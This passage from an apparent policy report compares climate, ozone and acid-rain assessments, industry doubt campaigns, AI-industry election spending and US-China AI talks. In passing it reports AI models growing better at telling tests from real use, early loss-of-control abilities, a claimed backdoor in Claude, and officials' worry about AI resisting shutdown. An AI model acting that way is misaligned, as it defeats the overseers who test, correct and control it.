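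A government can also withdraw from an international assessment body. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his officials to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists both the IPCC and the UN climate treaty. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House accused many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies" and "global governance" at odds with American sovereignty and economic strength.

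The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer attending meetings, paying or nominating authors. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) reports that the United States had already missed both of the panel's 2025 meetings, its first absences since 1988. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. Fifty-five authors from American institutions are still working on the next assessment, but no American official will have approved its wording, so Washington will be able to reject the findings without going back on its own approval.

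### What the climate reports achieved

Observers credit each of the IPCC's first four assessments with an important part in advancing the UN climate talks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The first came out in 1990, two years before the climate treaty, and the second in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries. The dates alone are weak evidence that the assessments led to these agreements, because governments often time the reports to feed into talks they have already planned.

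Researchers therefore look for more direct evidence. They can count how often official decisions cite a report, but officials also cite reports to justify what they had already decided. Tracing a single decision is slower but more convincing. In October 2018, a week after the 1.5°C report came out, British ministers asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the country's target in light of it. The advisers recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050 instead of by 80%, and Parliament put that target into law the following June. The British government already wanted to act, and the report helped it decide how far to go. Researchers can also compare countries that received the same report, such as Britain and Saudi Arabia.

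The assessments look less effective when judged by total emissions. Annual greenhouse gas emissions rose by the equivalent of 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2010, although the IPCC had published two assessments before that decade and published two more during it. Emissions might have risen faster without the reports, but nobody can test that. The arguments in Berlin suggest a more modest achievement. Delegates approved the finding that greenhouse gas emissions were still rising, even as they fought over how to divide countries into groups, whose growth to mention and, above all, who should pay.

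### Two explanations of the Montreal Protocol

Governments have done far more to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The following year, an assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization predicted large losses worldwide if CFC use kept growing. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs, and emissions fell by more than 95%.

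In a 1992 study of the treaty, the political scientist Peter Haas gave scientists much of the credit for it. Atmospheric scientists and officials in the US government and the UN's environment programme who shared a view of the danger kept their governments informed and helped make a strong treaty official American policy. Britain and France, where such experts had less influence, held out longer. Haas's account also fits what happened at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. In the 1970s one of its executives dismissed the theory that CFCs destroy ozone as "purely speculative". In March 1988, less than two weeks after a NASA panel reported that ozone was already declining around the world, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

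Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, emphasises national self-interest. He compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States refused to ratify, using estimates that were available to American officials or widely cited at the time. The Montreal estimates came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the Kyoto estimates from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives the expected effects on the United States alone, in billions of dollars. The two studies used different methods and price years, so only large differences between their figures are meaningful.

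| What happens | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, everyone complies | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, the US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, everyone complies | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, the US acts alone | About 0 | 325 | −325 |

By these figures, each dollar the United States spent on the Montreal cuts would bring it about $170 in benefits if every country took part, and $65 if no other country did. The United States gained from restraint whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Each dollar spent on Kyoto would have brought it about four cents, so American officials could believe climate scientists completely and still think the treaty a bad deal.

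Self-interest also helps to explain Europe's behaviour. Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's biggest producers. The government questioned the evidence on ozone for years. American companies had faced limits on CFCs since 1978, so a treaty would impose those limits on their competitors and create a market for substitutes. Yet European governments later pushed harder than Washington for cuts in greenhouse gases. If some countries were just more willing to trust scientists, the same ones should have led both times.

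The figures are open to argument. Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss, and how much wider the remedies must be. Sunstein claimed only that officials of both parties saw the Kyoto treaty as a poor bargain, not that the estimates for it were correct. He thought a better-designed climate agreement would be in the world's interest.

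Haas and Sunstein are partly describing the same events. The projected benefits of the Montreal Protocol came mainly from preventing more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, which nobody could have predicted without the scientists' work. The president's economic advisers then put a value on the lives saved, and their study helped settle an argument inside the Reagan administration. The scientists showed the United States what its interests were, and those interests happened to favour a ban.

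AI would resemble the ozone problem if most of the danger to each country came from its own systems, but it would resemble climate change if a rival's systems were as dangerous to a country as its own.

### The trees that changed West Germany's mind

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain. From the late 1960s Swedish and Norwegian scientists blamed Britain, West Germany and other countries for killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. In 1979 more than 30 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, but it did not require specific cuts in emissions, which West Germany and other countries had resisted.

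In the early 1980s German scientists warned that the country's forests were dying. Magazines printed photographs of bare trees, and by 1984 official surveys counted about half of the forest area as damaged. The government had already announced a change in its position at a conference in Stockholm in June 1982. In 1983 it ordered its large power stations to cut their emissions, and it pressed neighbouring countries to do the same. In 1985, 21 countries, including the Soviet Union, promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels, but Britain, Poland and the United States refused.

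The Scandinavian evidence had been available for more than a decade before the belief that Germans would suffer too changed West German policy. This fits Sunstein's explanation better than Haas's. The forecast was also partly wrong. The great majority of the forests survived, and researchers later found that drought, pests and poor soils could cause similar symptoms. The cuts were still worth making because sulphur was harming lakes and soils, although later evidence weakened West Germany's reason for making them.

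### How RAINS divided up the cuts

The 30% target was simple and arbitrary. It did not account for where a country's sulphur landed or how much it would cost to remove. For the next agreement, negotiators used RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a computer model that scientists had been building since 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna.

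RAINS started with the fuel each country burned and the sulphur this released. It then ranked ways to cut that sulphur, such as switching fuels or fitting filters to power stations, from cheapest to most expensive. It divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres wide and used weather data to calculate what share of each country's emissions would fall on each square. Every square had a critical load, the most acid its lakes and soils could absorb without long-term harm.

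The model then searched for the cheapest set of cuts that met a target in every square. If country i emits E<sub>i</sub> and cuts r<sub>i</sub> at a cost of C<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>), and a share t<sub>ij</sub> of its emissions falls on square j, the task is to make the total cost ΣC<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>) as small as possible while keeping

Σ t<sub>ij</sub>(E<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>) ≤ D<sub>j</sub>

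for every square, where D<sub>j</sub> is the amount of sulphur allowed there.

In an invented example, two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake receives 20% of the first country's sulphur and 5% of the second's, or 25 units in all, but can absorb only 10. Negotiators decide to close 60% of that gap, so 9 fewer units must reach the lake. Each unit costs $1 million to remove in the first country and $500,000 in the second. If both make the same percentage cut, each must remove 36 units, at a total cost of $54 million. The cheapest solution is for the first country to remove 45 units for $45 million and the second to do nothing. Removing a unit costs half as much in the second country, but only a quarter as much of its sulphur reaches the lake, so keeping a unit out of the lake costs twice as much there.

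European governments chose the same 60% because even the best available technology could not bring every square below its critical load. RAINS then calculated a different cut for each country. In the sulphur protocol signed in Oslo in June 1994, Germany promised to cut its emissions to 87% below their 1980 level by 2005, while Spain promised a 35% cut by 2000. The governments still bargained over the results. Britain accepted an 80% cut but negotiated a deadline of 2010.

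### Why both blocs accepted the model

The institute that built RAINS belonged to neither side. Scientific organisations from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded it in 1972, and scientists from East and West worked there together. The Reagan administration ended government support for American membership in the early 1980s, but a private American academy took over the membership and the institute survived.

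Governments could also check the model. They supplied figures for their own energy use and emissions, and national experts mapped the critical loads. A monitoring network that the 1979 convention had adopted, with centres in Oslo and Moscow, calculated where sulphur fell. RAINS was simple enough to run on a personal computer, so officials could try out proposals themselves. British and Swedish teams built similar models and got broadly the same answers. Critical loads also gave negotiators limits to aim for, somewhat like the known threshold that helped players cooperate in the climate experiments.

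RAINS had an easier task than an AI forecaster would. The figures it needed were not military secrets, and monitoring stations could reveal when a country's claims did not match its pollution. By 1994 the Cold War was over, and the collapse of heavy industry was already reducing emissions in Eastern Europe. Scientists from rival blocs had built a model that both sides accepted during the Cold War, but governments used it to guide their emission cuts only after that rivalry had ended.

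### Three things an assessment needs

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared many such assessments in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They concluded that an assessment influences people who find it salient (it bears on a choice they face), credible (its facts and methods are sound) and legitimate (the process treated them fairly and considered their concerns). Different audiences can judge the same assessment differently, and improving one quality may damage another. The IPCC's approval sessions make its summaries more legitimate to governments. In 2014 these sessions also removed some of the most salient material, and Stavins thought they had reduced the summary's scientific integrity.

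RAINS did well on all three counts. It gave each government a figure for the cut under negotiation, used data that the government had helped to supply, and came from an institute that both blocs had founded. The 1.5°C report was salient and credible to British ministers. American officials had joined in accepting it but still did not want to act on it.

### Two attempts to do this for AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC report on AI. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio leads it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and an advisory panel included nominees from the European Union, the United Nations and about 30 countries, including China. According to Time, the United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

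The experts found that AI had improved quickly in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, though it still failed at some simple tasks. Several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. Current systems were not yet capable enough to cause a large-scale loss of control, but they showed early signs of some of the abilities needed. The experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was, so the report gave no agreed probability.

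The report is fairly credible because its authors control its content and admit where they disagree. Its salience is more limited, because a government deciding whether to pause would learn what could go wrong but not how likely it was or how much a pause would help. Governments also lack the sense of ownership they would have if they had approved the report line by line. Washington could withdraw its support without having to explain why it was rejecting a sentence, since its delegates never had to agree to each one.

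The United Nations took a more political route when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but it still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts.

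The panel summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year for a UN meeting on AI governance. The UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel does no research and recommends no policies. It has a strong claim to legitimacy with the countries that voted for it, particularly those with no large AI companies. The Assembly limited it to non-military matters, which probably made it easier to approve but means it can't assess the military advantage that a government would fear giving to its rival.

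Washington therefore refused to support either effort, while Beijing backed both. The American objection to the panel was about who should govern AI, not any finding, so better science would not answer it. An assessment that Washington and Beijing organised between themselves might be more acceptable to the Americans but would have less standing in the rest of the world.

### Faster, more secret and harder to share out

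The IPCC takes about six years over each full assessment, and in late 2025 its members again failed to agree when to deliver the next one. Some wanted the reports ready for a review of climate policy in 2028, while others wanted more time to read drafts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The climate changes slowly enough for this pace to be workable. The International AI Safety Report comes out every year, and two shorter updates followed in the autumn of 2025, but new systems can still make its evidence out of date. It can come out that quickly partly because no government has to approve each line.

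Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. IPCC authors work from published studies, and anyone can measure the air, but much of the best evidence about AI is secret. Guest and Williams note that a rival who learned where a country's AI was weak could attack that weakness, and a rival who was more certain of its strength might act more boldly. They think experts could still discuss testing methods, how accidents might happen, and limits nobody should cross. That would be enough for a useful report on how to assess AI, but not for a forecast of the danger.

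The gains from AI are also harder to share. A country that stopped making CFCs lost some money, or made some by selling substitutes, but it did not become vulnerable to a rival. The same was true of cutting the emissions that cause acid rain, so RAINS could assign Germany a much larger cut than Spain. A similar model for AI would select the restraints that removed the most danger at the lowest cost. It would probably start with the country that had the most capable systems, and that country would have to stop while its rival caught up.

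## Organised campaigns to cast doubt on agreed risks

Companies can lose as much from restraint as countries do, and some have tried to prevent it by persuading the public that an agreed danger was still in doubt. Tobacco and oil companies did this for decades. Historians know a good deal about how they planned it because leaks and lawsuits later exposed many of their internal papers.

### How tobacco companies sold doubt

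In December 1953, soon after researchers had produced cancer in mice with tobacco tar, the heads of America's largest tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, they set up a research committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from the floor below its own offices. *TIRC Announced* reports that on 4 January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. In the text, which PBS reprinted, the companies questioned the mouse experiments and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". The promise sounded responsible, but it also implied that nobody yet knew whether smoking caused cancer.

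Some executives were more certain in private. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes a 1963 memo in which Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

A colleague of Yeaman's explained the strategy in a 1969 memo. He wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts the public already had in mind (quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*). Three years later, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, proposed creating doubt by telling people that smokers might differ from others in heredity or stress, and that viruses or air pollution might cause the diseases blamed on smoking (memo reproduced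 in Landman's *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*). If other causes seemed equally likely, the industry would not have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

### The oil industry's plan

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main American trade association, sent colleagues a draft plan. People from Exxon, Chevron, an electricity company and several conservative policy groups had helped to write it. The *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and the treaty's supporters seemed out of touch with reality.

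The planners wanted $600,000 for a media programme that would train five scientists new to the public debate, $5 million for a data centre to serve as an alternative to the IPCC, and $300,000 to reach Congress, state officials and schools. They said they preferred to argue about science because opposing the treaty on cost alone made the United States look selfish, which pushed its negotiators into concessions. If the science seemed weak, they argued, the negotiators could refuse.

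This was a draft that still needed funding, and it soon leaked. By 27 April a member of Congress was denouncing it in the House (Congressional Record, 1998). It is therefore better evidence of what the industry wanted than of what it did.

Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming well. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the projections they examined, from 1977 to 2003, proved accurate. On average, the company's scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Yet in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted company papers from 1988 and 1989 that set out to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Exxon denies misleading anyone, and its scientists published much of their work. But accurate forecasts from its own employees did not stop the company from promoting doubt.

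### Experts, certainty and assessors

The tobacco and oil industries both paid for research by experts whose views suited them. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 article in the medical journal JAMA, examines how lawyers helped select the outside projects that tobacco companies funded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for action on climate change, covers ExxonMobil's funding of Wei-Hock Soon, a researcher who attributes much of the recent warming to the sun, in *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015). A company can make a rare opinion look common by paying to publicise it, though the payment does not prove that the scientist is wrong or insincere.

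An industry can also block a precaution more subtly, by demanding certainty instead of disputing measurements. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage, it is worth buying when the danger is more than 10% likely. The industry can still block it by persuading legislators to wait until scientists are 95% sure.

Companies and their allies also attacked the people who assessed the evidence. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes cancer. Less than three weeks later, George Weissman, the president of Philip Morris, privately called the report a "propaganda blast", according to SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz publicly accused IPCC authors of improperly changing a chapter after governments had accepted it. The IPCC replied that the authors had followed its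 rules.

Seitz is a central figure in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They argue that a few physicists who had made their careers in Cold War science attacked the evidence on one danger after another, including tobacco, acid rain, ozone loss and global warming. Seitz had earlier run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Oreskes and Conway think these men acted mainly out of belief in free markets and saw environmental rules as a step towards socialism.

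Oreskes and Conway say another physicist, William Nierenberg, shaped a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report to make warming look less urgent. His son Nicolas, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, raised a serious objection in 2010. After studying the records, they argued that the report reflected what its committee believed at the time. Nicolas had an obvious reason to defend his father, but other historians can check the documents. If he is right, Oreskes and Conway mistook ordinary caution for an attempt to create doubt, which is an easy mistake to make in hindsight.

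### What the campaigns achieved

The oil industry's planners had some evidence that casting doubt on climate science would increase opposition to the Kyoto treaty. In their survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted human influence on the climate. But the question omitted how few scientists held this view, and people who said they were "more likely" to oppose the treaty may not have opposed it.

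Sander van der Linden and colleagues published a better test in 2017, an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing global warming raised their own estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a petition from thousands of supposed experts who disagreed, the gain disappeared. The experiment measured beliefs just after reading and did not track votes in later years.

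The effect on policy is harder to establish. In July 1997, nine months before the oil industry's plan, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or set no limits for developing countries. That fits Sunstein's view that America rejected Kyoto largely because of its expected cost.

Tobacco companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, but most Americans came to believe it. Gallup found that the share who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. By then a cigarette distributor was complaining that people believed the "wild statistical claims" of health officials, in a comment reprinted in *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025). Some of the people who disputed the research on smoking also attacked the science on ozone, but governments still signed the Montreal Protocol.

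A company can profit greatly from a campaign that eventually fails, because it keeps earning money in the meantime. Delay could matter more for AI than for tobacco. If companies automate AI research within a few years, restraint that is delayed by ten years could come too late to help.

### The AI industry's political money

The AI industry's best-documented political effort is its spending on the November 2026 US elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

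Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules and says it spent more than $63 million. Stan cites a tracker that found only $79 million from AI super PACs in races for Congress. Spending on other races may explain part of the gap between that figure and the two networks' combined total, since Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on a candidate for governor of Florida.

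The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won at least 41 of 48 races, but many of those seats were safe. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups in competitive races went to candidates who lost. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good.

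The advertisements often didn't mention AI. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a plan to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity instead. So the election spending, unlike the Frank Statement, is mainly meant to influence who makes the law rather than what the public believes about a danger.

Companies also press for particular laws. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws in New York and California. *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* (Common Dreams) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override them. People can have good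 reasons to favour one national law, since fifty different state laws would be hard to follow. But if Congress blocked the state laws and then passed none of its own, developers would face very few rules.

### The charge of exaggerated danger

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that favour them. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

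Large AI companies could plausibly have a commercial motive for warning about AI's risks, because regulation can burden smaller rivals more. If a safety law cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would lose half. Warnings can also be good advertising, because a technology that might threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth buying.

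This side has money too. Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic and some of the rest from anonymous donors, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. In the partisan newsletter article *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, sayerji (2026) complains that the campaign group ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and advised on an American one, and that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned its role. The article adds that ControlAI's only publicly named funder led an early investment in Anthropic. The newsletter had to correct its claim that ControlAI had drafted both bills. A ban on superintelligence also seems unlikely to benefit Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most powerful AI.

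Other evidence counts against the charge. California's 2025 safety law, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small competitors avoid most of the cost. Many people who warn about AI are academics with no product to sell. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with the warning described earlier, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Giving up a job is some evidence that a person is sincere, though sincere people can overestimate a danger.

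A company may both believe its warnings and profit from them. A government would then need to check the evidence for the danger and, separately, whether the proposed law favours the company.

The largest difference from tobacco is that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies issued warnings themselves. Yeaman's memo was damaging because he admitted in it what his industry publicly denied, whereas a leaked memo in which an AI executive feared losing control would reveal little that executives have not already said. But people in the same company can warn of the danger and oppose rules to reduce it. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million while he was president of OpenAI. OpenAI says it has not funded or supported the group, and NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

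### Telling organised doubt from honest dissent

Honest people disagree widely about AI. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project, for example, gave reasons for their low estimates. A campaign to spread doubt differs from honest disagreement in several ways.

Hidden funding is the easiest sign of an organised campaign to look for, and it matters because listeners cannot allow for an interest they don't know about. Some donors, though, stay anonymous for innocent reasons. A private belief that contradicts a public claim is better evidence, but it usually comes out only through a leak or a lawsuit. Yeaman's memo reached the public about thirty years after he wrote it. Refusing to say what evidence would be enough is also revealing. Someone paid to prevent a decision can ask for more research whatever the results, whereas the sceptics in the 2023 project named events that would raise their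 estimates.

The social media campaign funded by the American nonprofit Build American AI is a useful test case. In May 2026, WIRED reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. In a sample script, a parent worries that China could take American jobs and get her children's personal data.

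The evidence of hidden funding is fairly strong. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found records showing that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. One influencer labelled her post as an advertisement but named the sponsor only later. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked the group to an anonymous account that mocked people worried about AI and to another that posed as someone with those worries.

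A wider investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, is less conclusive. It identified more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, and one of their posts mentioned Build American AI. Model Republic belongs to an industry watchdog and inferred the payments largely from tracking links. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, cautions that nothing conclusively ties Nvidia to the posts that favoured it.

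None of these reports includes an internal paper in which Build American AI's leaders admit to a danger that they deny in public. That doesn't clear the group, since the tobacco papers took a long time to emerge, but it isn't a reason to assume guilt either. The sample script was about China and did not dispute the danger of losing control of AI. A fair way to settle the remaining question would be to ask the group which test result would make it support a limit on new systems. So far the evidence points to covert persuasion, but not to a campaign that denies an agreed risk. Critics of the group's anonymous donors should also ask Public First about its own anonymous donors.

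### Doubt at home and agreement abroad

American officials joined other governments in approving the IPCC's 1995 finding of a human influence on the climate. The oil industry's planners then wanted Congress and the public to question the finding, so that American negotiators would concede less at the next round of talks. A government that accepts a joint finding about AI could face the same resistance at home.

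The American system makes such resistance easier. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so opponents need only 34 to block it. An ordinary law usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so opponents need 41. A president could make a looser agreement without the Senate, but a successor could drop it.

Paid messages about China could prevent restraint without raising any doubt about AI's dangers. In the earlier example with a 20% danger, a state did better by holding back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too. If the messages persuade American officials and voters that China will race whatever the United States does, their confidence that China would hold back may fall below two-thirds, and the United States would then race even though it accepted the forecast.

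A rival state can also spread a domestic dispute. The digital risk company Alethea counted around 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, some of them aimed at Americans. As Roth (2026) notes in *Whose AI?*, nobody has shown that these mentions changed public opinion, and a Gallup poll in March had already found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre where they lived. Roth worries that companies and officials will use findings like Alethea's to discredit honest critics. An American scientist who publicly agreed with a Chinese estimate of AI's dangers could also be suspected of helping a rival.

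China's state media have also used the influencer campaign. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* cited WIRED's report as evidence that Americans were inflating the Chinese threat to serve their own industry. The campaign was real and American journalists had exposed it, so a Chinese official who read the article would have reason to ask who had paid for the next American warning about AI.

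## What the United States and China agreed as their views of the risk moved closer

Chinese officials were suspicious of American talk about AI's dangers long before the influencer campaign. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed those dangers at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised official talks. Their governments have since come to describe the risks in more similar terms, so their agreements in that time are a rough test of whether closer views lead to restraint.

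### The talks in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips abroad, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally suspect a trap when Washington proposes limits on a technology.

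Americans disagree about why the talks went badly. Sullivan thinks the Chinese found loss of control abstract because their companies were mostly applying AI in industry rather than trying to build artificial general intelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He told the same newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American work closely, and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different path.

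MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates for the discussion's drift towards politics and trade. The United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. If they are right, the meeting revealed little about what Chinese scientists believed, and the two countries' views may have moved less since then than they appear to have.

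### A promise that cost little

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already wanted human control for its own reasons. The diplomats negotiated when and where to announce it, and neither side made its policy depend on the other's.

Agreeing to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches was easier than agreeing to slow down AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would save a state some time in a crisis, which it values at 5, but would add a 1% chance of an accidental war, which it scores at −1,000. The expected loss of 10 would outweigh the gain of 5, so the state would keep humans in charge even if it expected its rival to break the promise. Slowing down AI is harder to agree on because a state that holds back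 may let its rival win the race.

Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks. He said the team didn't seem very interested. The two governments held no official AI dialogue for the next two years.

### The alarm over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions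 about an emergency channel.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Both governments had other motives. Bessent said he did not think the discussions would be happening if China were leading the AI race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the arrangement and then spread them worldwide. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing, which had economic problems at home, wanted to extend a trade truce and prevent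 new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful, describing the prospects for long-term cooperation on AI as promising.

### More agreement and less trust

At an AI conference in Shanghai that July, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to safety. He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites the speech as evidence that the two governments were moving closer. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also notes that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to discuss artificial general intelligence and safety testing in public. In June the Trump administration had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security.

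But Xiao thinks mistrust grew at the same time. When a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model close to the best American ones, people in Washington debated whether Chinese developers had copied abilities from American systems, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A Chinese government body reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model from internal use. Xiao criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while adding restrictions on China, and Beijing for requesting serious technical talks without saying publicly what it hoped to get from them.

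The two sides may also use the same words differently. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreign threats. An American official might think of the risk of an AI system resisting shutdown, while a Chinese official might think of the risk of depending on American chips. The two governments could therefore sign an agreement that used the phrase and still disagree about what it required.

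### An alert channel without an agreed alarm

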